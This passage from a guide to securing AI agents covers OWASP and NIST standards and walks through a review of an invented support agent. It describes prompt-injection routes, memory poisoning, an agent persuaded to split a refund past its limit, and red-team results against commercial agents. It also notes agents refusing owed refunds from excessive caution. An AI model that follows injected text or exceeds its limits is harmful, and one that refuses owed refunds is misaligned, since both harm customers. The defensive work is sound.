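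Princeton researchers told NIST in March 2026 that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of more than 80 submissions. An agent that handled 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at the lower figure and once every 100 days at the higher one. The undefended agent in the original CaMeL tests completed 84% of its harmless tasks, which is far below that range, although benchmark tasks differ from work in critical infrastructure.

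The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, is more willing to accept risk in exchange for usefulness. It argues that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance, and that developers can add probabilistic ones such as classifiers. In one of its examples, an agent updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Granting access for each task and revoking it afterwards would be safer, but it would interrupt the recurring work that makes the agent useful. The Forum also notes that users who are more skilled and more tolerant of risk may be better placed to use agents for sensitive work.

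The tests of CaMeL support the Forum's point about lost usefulness, since switching on CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of harmless runs completed. But the Forum proposes more than classifiers. In its brief, it calls for limits outside the model's reasoning that text in the context can't override, and Wallsten and Oh Lam list it among the organisations that asked NIST for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. The two sides agree on much of the engineering but disagree about whether a company should use an agent for sensitive work while the engineering is still immature.

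Both have a stake in the answer. The Forum's members sell the models, while the agencies have to deal with breaches and lose little when a company decides not to use an agent.

The Forum is right that strict limits can make an agent useless. But given the results of the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, a company can't replace those limits with a classifier for actions that are irreversible or have severe consequences.

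One weakness of the agencies' rule is that it sets no threshold for "low-risk". Their more detailed advice, to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, is more useful to a reviewer. They also recommend human review or approval for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

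The hiring agent handles personal data and affects people's careers, so launching it goes against the agencies' advice even if a recruiter approves every message. A company that launches it anyway should record why, and the person who accepts the residual risk should sign that record.

### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 contains 191 requirements, each meant to be something an assessor can test. Jim Manico founded the project, which follows the model of OWASP's older standard for web applications. The 12 chapters cover:

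- training data, input validation, and changes to models
- infrastructure, access control, and the supply chain for models
- model behaviour and outputs, memory and vector databases, and agents
- MCP servers, resistance to attack, and monitoring

Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP says most systems in production should aim for at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The hiring agent needs at least Level 2.

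OWASP also maintains a research wiki that explains, for each requirement, which attacks it addresses, how to check it and how mature the available tools are. The standard doesn't include a method for assessing risk. A company that implemented all its controls could still have an agent that misjudges qualified applicants.

### Four requirements and their wording

A company that puts a requirement in a contract has to name the version, because the requirements' wording and numbering both changed before release. In version 1.0, requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." In *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft of the same chapter, C9.4.3 covers tamper-evident logs. The draft's rule on credentials has a different number and also requires rapid revocation and rotation when there are signs of compromise. A supplier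 that promised to meet "C9.4.3" could mean either version's requirement. OWASP recommends writing v1.0-C9.4.3.

Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* summarises the released requirements for agents and tool servers. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security testing. The examples below on outputs and memory come from drafts, so a company should check them against version 1.0 before using them. The draft on outputs is a Japanese translation, *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*.

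| Subject | Requirement | Status of the wording | What it means for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Credentials "rotate on a defined schedule" | Version 1.0 | The keys for email, calendars and applicant records change at set intervals |
| Tool servers | Screen what an MCP server returns for indirect prompt injection before it enters the context | Beard's summary of version 1.0 | Software scans meeting titles from the calendar server |
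| Outputs | Check all model output against a strict schema and reject whatever doesn't match | Draft | An invitation with an unexpected field doesn't go out |
| Memory | Restrict each agent to "its own memory namespace" | Draft | The agent that reads CVs can't change the notes of the one that schedules interviews |

None of these controls is sufficient alone. Screening is probabilistic, so an assessor can confirm that it runs on every response but not that it will catch every attack. The interview invitation that disclosed a rival's salary would have passed the schema check. Separate memories keep notes planted in one agent's memory from reaching another agent, but they don't protect the agent that stored them.

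Beard also lists firmer requirements for tool servers, including an allow-list, access token validation on each request and permission checks for individual tools. These requirements are easier to test because a request from an unlisted server or with an expired token should always fail.

### How an assessor would verify one

Suppose the hiring agent has four credentials, for the email service, the calendar, the applicant database and the model provider. To verify v1.0-C9.4.3, an assessor could work through five steps:

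1. List the credentials from the agent's settings and again from each service's own records. Cline's staff missed a working token because they relied on one management page.
2. Ask for the written schedule. In this example, the company says it replaces every credential after 30 days.
3. Compare the dates of issue. Three credentials are 3, 12 and 25 days old, but the one for the applicant database is 140 days old.
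4. Trigger a rotation in a test environment and try the old credential afterwards. The service should reject it.
5. Run an ordinary task with the new credential, because staff may switch rotation off if it keeps breaking the agent.

The agent fails because of the database credential. The assessor should keep the two lists, the schedule, the dates and the log of the rejected attempt as evidence, and repeat the third step after the company fixes the problem.

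A company could meet the requirement for a defined schedule by replacing its credentials once a year, but an attacker could then use a stolen one for months. Even a 30-day schedule might not have helped Cline, where someone may have held the stolen token for only about a week before using it. The company therefore also needs to set a maximum lifetime for credentials and a deadline for revoking them after an alert.

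### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP is better known for its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The other seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

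Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, according to Invicti, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. It weighted the two sources, basing the ranking on the practitioners' vote and using the incidents as a check.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the vote, although relatively few of the recorded incidents involved it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says the vote and the incidents matched most clearly on excessive agency.

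Ranking risks by incident counts alone can understate some of them, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws that someone has found and reported in a product. An attack on one company's private agent may never appear. But a vote can reflect whatever has been in the news, so OWASP was sensible to compare the votes with the incident counts.

An entry in a risk list, such as "excessive agency", isn't a requirement that an agent can pass or fail. The draft chapter on agents makes part of that risk testable by requiring approval requests to show the full recipient, amount and command "without truncation or transformation". The approval window in the WhatsApp demonstration would have failed this requirement because the stolen messages were out of view.

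OWASP describes its lists as a way to raise awareness and the verification standard as the source of detailed controls. This also applies to its separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which AgenticRail's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* dates to December 2025. A reviewer can use both lists to look for missing threats and then choose requirements for the ones that apply.

### The Agent Control Standard and NIST's overlays

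In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard extends its existing advice on agents towards "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls that act while the agent is working. The verification standard instead gives an assessor things to check. A supplier's claim that its product supports the Agent Control Standard is not evidence that the controls work, so the buyer should still send the product a forbidden tool call and confirm that it is blocked.

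NIST is preparing control overlays for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, adapted from a standard baseline for a particular use. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue for information systems. A company could therefore use an overlay for agents to see which existing controls to apply and how to adapt them, without a separate security programme for AI. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that this was the most common request in the March submissions.

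NIST's control overlays for agents aren't ready. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. Single agents and groups of agents are still among the proposed use cases. The main change in October was the project's name, after an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, a company launching an agent has to choose its own controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue.

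### What is legally binding

The six agencies' guidance, OWASP's publications and NIST's proposed overlays don't create legal duties for private companies, but they can acquire legal force indirectly. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's eventual standard to influence negligence cases, government contracts and insurance. A company could also bind itself by promising a customer that its agent meets AISVS Level 2.

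The European Union's AI Act is binding and classes systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. Its bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025. Vendors disagree on when the high-risk duties start. SoftwareSeni's *OWASP AI Testing Guide* gives August 2026, while AgenticRail gives December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 set the August 2026 date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as recruitment until December 2027 at the latest. The later date is probably current, but a company should confirm it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, it is safer to assume that the duties already apply.

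The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data whether or not a system uses AI. It requires security appropriate to the risk, and a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. It also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Using an agent to reject job applicants without a recruiter's involvement could therefore be unlawful even if nobody attacks the agent.

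US federal agencies must already apply controls from NIST's catalogue to their own systems, and those controls cover agents running on those systems even without a finished overlay. The September executive order also binds federal departments, but the instruction that led to October's name change concerns terminology and adds no security controls.

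## A complete review of one customer-support agent

An online shop sells household goods and receives 20,000 support tickets a month. It wants an agent that reads the tickets, searches the help centre, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $50 and remembers customers' preferences. The shop, its staff and every figure about them are invented, but figures attributed to a named company or study are real.

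The reviewer is a security engineer from outside the team that built the agent. Joan Petrie, the director of customer service, owns the agent and will have to accept or refuse the remaining risk.

### Data and tool inventory

The team's proposal listed five abilities. The reviewer compares this list with the agent's configuration and each service's record of issued credentials, and adds a sixth ability, sending replies, which is the most obvious way for private data to leak.

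| Component (illustrative) | What it reads | What it changes or sends |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Messages, attachments, the sender's account number | Nothing |
| Help-centre search | 400 articles and the comments below them | Nothing |
| Order lookup | Names, addresses, items, delivery notes | Nothing |
| Refunds | Price and payment method | Pays up to $50 |
| Memory | Saved preferences | Adds, edits and deletes preferences |
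| Replies | Nothing | Sends text to a customer |

The lead engineer is responsible for the inventory and submits the configuration and credential records as evidence. Any tool or credential missing from the inventory blocks the launch.

The agent has all three of the properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it needs supervision or some other reliable check. The shop doesn't want staff to approve every small refund, so the software behind each tool has to do the checking. As a guide, the reviewer lets the agent do only what the customer could do on the shop's website. Refunds are the one exception, because customers can request them but not grant them. The $50 limit is meant to make that exception tolerable.

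### Who can write each input

| Input (illustrative) | Who can write it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets and attachments | Anyone, including the author of a forwarded email | Treat as untrusted |
| Help-centre articles | Five support writers | Index after a second writer approves |
| Comments on articles | Anyone with an account | Remove from the index |
| Order records | The shop's software, but customers write the delivery notes | Return fixed fields only |
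| Memories | The agent, using the customer's words | Accept listed values only |
| Standing instructions | Two engineers | Require both to approve a change |

The team had overlooked the comments and the delivery notes. A hostile comment is more dangerous than a hostile ticket, because it could reach every customer whose question retrieved it. The content manager submits a list of the accounts that can write to each source. The launch can't go ahead if the help-centre index still contains text from outside the shop.

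The tickets themselves have to stay. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found ways to use public forms to extract business data from agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. Both vendors have issued patches. A support ticket is the same kind of public form, so the shop has to expect similar attempts.

### Harm table

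The harm table covers mistakes as well as attacks.

| Harm (illustrative ratings) | How it could happen | Severity | Can staff undo it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer receives another's address | Wrong order number, or a hostile ticket | High | No | Lookup tied to the customer's login |
| The agent tells someone a dangerous heater is safe | Outdated article, or a misread message | Severe | No | Staff answer safety complaints |
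| The agent pays a refund the customer isn't owed | Misread policy, or an invented complaint | Low | Rarely | $50 limit |
| The agent refuses a refund the customer is owed | Excessive caution | Medium | Yes, if the customer complains | A visible way to reach staff |
| A false preference changes later replies | Misunderstanding, or planted text | Low | Yes | Fixed list of preferences |

The agent can cause the most severe harm through its reply alone, without an attacker or any other tool, so reviewers who looked only at refunds and data would have missed it. The head of product safety submits the shop's past injury and fault reports to support the ratings. The shop cannot launch the agent while any severe harm lacks a control.

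### Permission table

| Tool (illustrative limits) | Permission | Evidence to submit | Responsible | Result that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The logged-in customer's orders from the past year | Log of 50 requests for other customers' orders | Database engineer | The database returns any of them |
| Refunds | Up to $50 per order, to the card that paid | Log of calls with larger amounts and other cards | Payments engineer | The payment service accepts any of them |
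| Help-centre search | Approved articles | Searches for phrases planted in a draft and a comment | Content manager | Either phrase appears |
| Replies | The customer's verified address | Log of attempts to add or change the recipient | Support engineer | A message reaches another address |

For the lookup and refund tests, engineers send the calls straight to the service, as if an attacker already controlled the model. This takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to write a ticket that tricks the model. Because the agent handles personal data, the reviewer also checks the table against OWASP's Level 2 requirements.

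The shop's login system, never the agent, decides who a customer is. A person who writes without logging in gets only general answers. A 2026 incident at Meta shows why this check matters. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general describes a flaw in an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over 20,000 accounts*, hackers could get password reset links sent to unverified email addresses, and the campaign lasted almost seven weeks.

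The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives the number of people affected as 20,225. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* adds that the number may be smaller, because some of the people who used those links may have been the rightful owners. Ordinary code could have compared the address with the one on the account and blocked the links, regardless of the chatbot's output. The drawback of the shop's rule is that customers who are locked out of their accounts have to wait for a member of staff.

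### Memory rules

The agent may remember four things: the customer's language, whether they prefer email or telephone, whether they need large print, and where to leave parcels. Each has a fixed list of values, so the agent cannot store free text in its memory.

| Rule (illustrative) | Evidence to submit | Responsible | Result that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a preference only when the customer asks | 100 tickets that mention preferences without asking the agent to save them | Support engineer | The agent saves any of them |
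| Accept only listed values, with source and date | Attempts to save other text directly | Database engineer | The store accepts an unlisted value |
| Keep each customer's memory separate | Requests made from a second account | Database engineer | One account reads another's preferences |
| Give no preference any effect on refunds or identity | The same refund request with every combination of preferences | Payments engineer | The payment service's decision changes |
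| Let customers see and delete entries | Deletion followed by a new session | Data protection officer | A deleted value returns |

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends similar rules, as well as checking each memory again for relevance and tampering when the system recalls it. Microsoft also scans new memories with classifiers, which a general assistant probably needs because its users want it to remember many kinds of information.

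The shop doesn't need classifiers as long as the agent stores only four fixed fields. This loses some convenience, because the agent can't remember, for example, that a customer is halfway through fitting a kitchen.

### Output checks

The reply software permits plain text and links to the shop's own help pages, and discards everything else. It also compares any sum of money in a reply with the payment record, so that the agent can't promise a $400 refund that nobody has approved. The support engineer submits a log of 100 replies to which the team has added images, outside links and false amounts. If the software sends any of these replies unchanged, the launch stops.

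Complaints about fire, smoke, electric shock or injury go to staff before the agent can answer. A word list catches most of them but would miss unusual wording such as "the kettle bit me", so the agent can also pass tickets to staff, and it cannot take them back. The head of product safety tests this with 200 past reports of dangerous faults. A single automatic reply to any of them blocks the launch. Some harmless tickets, such as questions about fire-resistant curtains, will also go to staff.

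### Test plan

The controls above limit individual tools. The test plan covers the complete agent, with the model, prompts and filter that will go live.

| Test (illustrative numbers) | Evidence to submit | Responsible | Result that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain another customer's data | Logs of 300 attempts | Security lead | One success |
| Obtain more than $50 for one order | Logs of 300 attempts | Security lead | One success |
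| Obtain an undeserved refund within the limit | Logs of 300 attempts | Support manager | More than 15 successes |
| Plant a memory that affects a later session | Logs of 300 two-session attempts | Security lead | One success |
| Handle ordinary tickets | Results for 400 past tickets | Support manager | Fewer than 360 correct outcomes, or more than 8 wrongly refused refunds |
| Stop the agent | Timed drill | Lead engineer | The agent can still act five minutes later |

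Petrie approves the last column before testing starts. Small undeserved refunds have a looser limit because each one costs little. Many honest customers also ask for refunds they aren't owed, so that limit is more about bargaining than crime. For the other attacks, even 300 failed attempts can't rule out an occasional success, so the plan doesn't replace the direct tests of each tool.

The testers need to know the shop's refund policy. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found that testing airline and retail agents with simulated customers who simply asked for forbidden things made the agents look safer than they were. Attackers who reasoned about the policy and looked for its edge cases succeeded much more often.

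Hostile customers may also persist, changing their approach during a conversation. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against such customers, and undefended agents took unauthorised actions in 17.3% of hostile conversations. Two defences, Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard, reduced this to 8.4% and 6.6%. But under Policy-Guard, the attacks also stopped agents from delivering an authorised resolution in about 23% of these conversations. Counting only unauthorised actions would miss this more common failure, so the shop's plan also covers wrongly refused refunds.

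The testers run every attack twice, once with the shop's injection filter on and once with it off. Petrie can use the results with the filter off to estimate how much damage to expect if attackers learn to get past it.

### Residual risk and the loss calculation

The residual-risk statement begins with refunds. The reviewer assumes, for illustration, that 0.1% of tickets are hostile, that 1% of those succeed, and that each success costs $50.

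20,000 tickets × 0.001 = 20 hostile tickets a month

20 × 0.01 × $50 = $10 expected loss a month

That is one successful attack every five months on average. If the attackers adapt and half of their tickets succeed, the expected loss rises to 20 × 0.5 × $50 = $500 a month. With a refund limit of $5,000, the expected loss would be $50,000 a month.

| Refund limit (illustrative) | 1% of attacks succeed | 50% succeed | All succeed |
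|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10 | $500 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

With the lower limit, the shop loses $1,000 a month even if every attack succeeds. It would expect to lose the same amount with the higher limit if its defences stopped 99% of attacks. The lower limit is safer because attackers can improve their success rate but can't change a limit set in the payment service.

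A 50% success rate is plausible. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that filters don't usually catch such fully developed attacks. It compares an agent to a human support worker. Customers will sometimes mislead the worker, so the employer uses deterministic systems to limit refunds.

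A filter can still be worth having, but how much to pay for it depends on the losses it would prevent. If attacks would otherwise succeed half the time, a filter that cut the rate to 1% would save $490 a month under the $50 limit, so one costing $2,000 a month would need some other justification. Under the $5,000 limit, the same filter would save $49,000 a month until attackers found a way around it.

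The number of hostile tickets can also change. SecurityWeek reports that some criminals shared videos and instructions for the Instagram attack. If a similar video raised the shop's share of hostile tickets from 0.1% to 10%, a 50% success rate would mean losing 2,000 × 0.5 × $50 = $50,000 a month, even with the low limit. So the shop also needs a limit on the agent's total refunds per day.

Leaked customer data needs a separate estimate because the refund limit doesn't cap the loss, which depends on how many people's records one successful attack can reach. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers, and notices and extra support would cost $30 for each person affected. If the database's check on the customer's login failed, a single attacker might copy all the customers' records, which would cost the shop $6 million. Even a 1% chance of this in a year gives an expected loss of $60,000, compared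 with between $120 and $6,000 a year for refunds.

That average is a poor guide, because the shop will most likely lose nothing and might lose $6 million. It also leaves out the customers' losses. Leaking one address to a violent former partner could do more harm than leaking thousands of orders for saucepans. In the statement, the reviewer therefore asks Petrie to accept the chance of a data leak only if every test of the login check has passed, instead of offering an acceptable rate of leaks. The reviewer also asks Petrie to accept the refund losses and some wrong answers.

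### The first decision

The first decision is to redesign the agent. It passes every test except one. In 4 of the 300 attempts to obtain more than $50, the tester persuaded it to refund a $400 order in eight parts.

The payment service rejected every call above $50, so the payments engineer's evidence had looked sound. But the service compared each call with the limit separately and never added up the amounts. The standing instructions told the agent to make only one refund per order, and it usually followed them.

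The failure also undermines the loss calculation, which assumed a limit that doesn't exist. If half of the 20 hostile tickets each cost the shop $400, it would lose $4,000 a month instead of $500, and more if attackers chose expensive orders. Petrie therefore can't use that calculation to accept the risk.

The team proposes to reword the instructions, and the reviewer refuses. The payments engineer changes the payment service instead:

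- It adds up the agent's refunds for each order and for each customer over 30 days, and rejects any refund that would take either total above $50.
- It reserves the money before paying, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same allowance.
- It stops all the agent's refunds for the day once they reach a set total.

The security lead then repeats the four successful attacks, has the testers make 300 new attempts, and sends 1,000 simultaneous calls directly to the payment service. No order or customer receives more than $50. The support manager reruns the ordinary tickets, and the results still pass.

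The new limits create some work. Of the 2,000 small refunds that staff paid last month, 90 would have exceeded the limit on a customer's total and gone to a person. At five minutes each, that comes to seven and a half hours a month.

### The second decision and the first release

The second decision is to approve with limits. Petrie signs the residual-risk statement, which includes the reason for proceeding: customers now wait two days for answers already in the help centre.

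For the first four weeks, the software sends the agent 5% of tickets, all from logged-in customers writing in English. Memory stays off. The agent's refunds can total at most $150 a day, about twice what the shop expects to pay on that share of tickets. Staff check every refund on the next working day and read 100 replies a week. From Friday morning until the check on Monday morning, the shop can lose at most $450 in refunds, however many attacks succeed.

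The agent is stopped at once if it discloses another customer's data or automatically replies to a safety complaint. If it makes more than three wrong refunds in a week, staff take back all refunds while the agent continues to answer questions. The support manager can use the stop control without asking Petrie first.

A month without incidents would be good evidence about ordinary mistakes but little evidence about attacks. The shop expects only one of the agent's roughly 1,000 tickets to be hostile, and there is a 37% chance that none will be, so the evidence about attackers still has to come from the testers.

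If the first month goes well, the shop raises the agent's share of tickets to 25% and then to 100%. It turns memory on later, as a separate step, so that staff can tell which change caused any new problem.

### Changes that require a new review

| Change | Example (illustrative) | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor retires the current version | The whole test plan, including every attack that ever succeeded |
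| Tool | The agent can change a delivery address | The whole review, starting with the inventory |
| Data source | The help-centre search includes product reviews | The list of writers, the harm table and the attacks through documents |
| Memory rule | The agent can save a free-text note | The memory rules and all two-session tests |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from $50 to $200 | The permission tests, the loss calculation and Petrie's decision |

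At a 50% success rate, the higher refund limit in the last row would raise the expected loss from $500 to $2,000 a month. Petrie might well accept that loss, but raising the limit must be a deliberate decision. The lead engineer submits a record of the live configuration each week, and any unreviewed difference from the approved configuration stops the agent. The shop also asks its model vendor for a fixed version, because otherwise the model could change without anyone at the shop knowing.

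A full review for every corrected article would stop the work, so approved edits to the help centre need only a rerun of the ordinary tickets. The shop also repeats its test attacks every three months, even when nothing has changed. This is useful because new kinds of attack can be discovered after launch. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* reports that automated testing found a new class of attacks after the Atlas browser launched, and OpenAI had to update the agent's model and safeguards.

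### How companies launch their own agents

Published launch procedures follow a similar order. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for running customer-support and other business agents. Each deployment begins with one job, such as resolving billing problems, and the agent gets only the knowledge and access that job requires. The customer decides which actions need approval and when a person should take over. Before launch, simulated conversations test whether the agent reaches the right outcome, follows policy and uses its tools correctly.

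OpenAI also expanded its own support agent in stages, starting with answering questions and later adding actions such as refunds (OpenAI, 2025). Support staff flag good and bad conversations, which become tests that run continuously. The shop could do the same with little extra work, since its staff will already be reading 100 replies a week.

Presence agents can change quickly. OpenAI reports that suggestions from its coding agent, Codex, helped cut the share of support calls passed to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. The customer's team can test each suggestion against the live version before approving a controlled rollout. That comparison suits changes of wording, but a suggestion that gave the agent a new permission would need further testing, because the old version's tests wouldn't cover the permission.

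According to OpenAI, Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, tests each new OpenAI model on transcripts of real conversations, including multi-step refunds. Intercom then compares models on live customers before deployment. A live comparison of resolution rates and customer satisfaction could favour a model that grants refunds too easily, so the shop would also need to count wrong refunds.

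Microsoft applies its procedure on a much larger scale. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June. Staff answer a few factual questions about a product, and software selects the requirements that apply. The shop could use the same method for changes, with one question for each row of its trigger table. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its rules require teams to document the residual risk and the reason for proceeding, and to be able to halt the system.

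Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate reviews for models and for the applications built on them. A small company should also review its application separately, because the vendor may have tested the model thoroughly but has never seen the company's refund tool.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a staged release. In August 2025, its *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial of a browser agent with 1,000 users. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites and some other sites, and wanted the rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

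The general release came a year later. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company replaced the test with a harder one. On the harder test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without those safeguards. With them, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5. The company was right to replace the original test, because a test that every model passes can't detect a decline.

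When Anthropic announced the trial, it did not say what rate would permit general release. Microsoft halts deployment of its sales and support agent, Ask Microsoft, if the agent misses certain quality bars, but doesn't disclose them. Both companies may have set their limits privately. A shop with a launch date to meet will find it harder to decide afterwards that 11.2% is close enough to zero if it has written down its limits beforehand.

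Anthropic also let the agent approve its own actions by default, subject to a classifier, on the same day as the general release. The shop's plan makes such changes at separate times. If problems had followed Anthropic's release, it would have been harder to tell whether they came from the larger number of users or from the change in approvals.

Copilot Cowork, the Microsoft agent that PromptArmor got to leak files, went through one of Microsoft's reviews for sensitive uses. It reached a limited group of customers in March 2026 and became generally available in June. According to Microsoft's report, users must approve any action that sends or changes content unless their original request allowed it. PromptArmor's attack used an exception for messages that users send to themselves. In the shop's permission table, an exception like that would need its own row and someone responsible for testing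 it.
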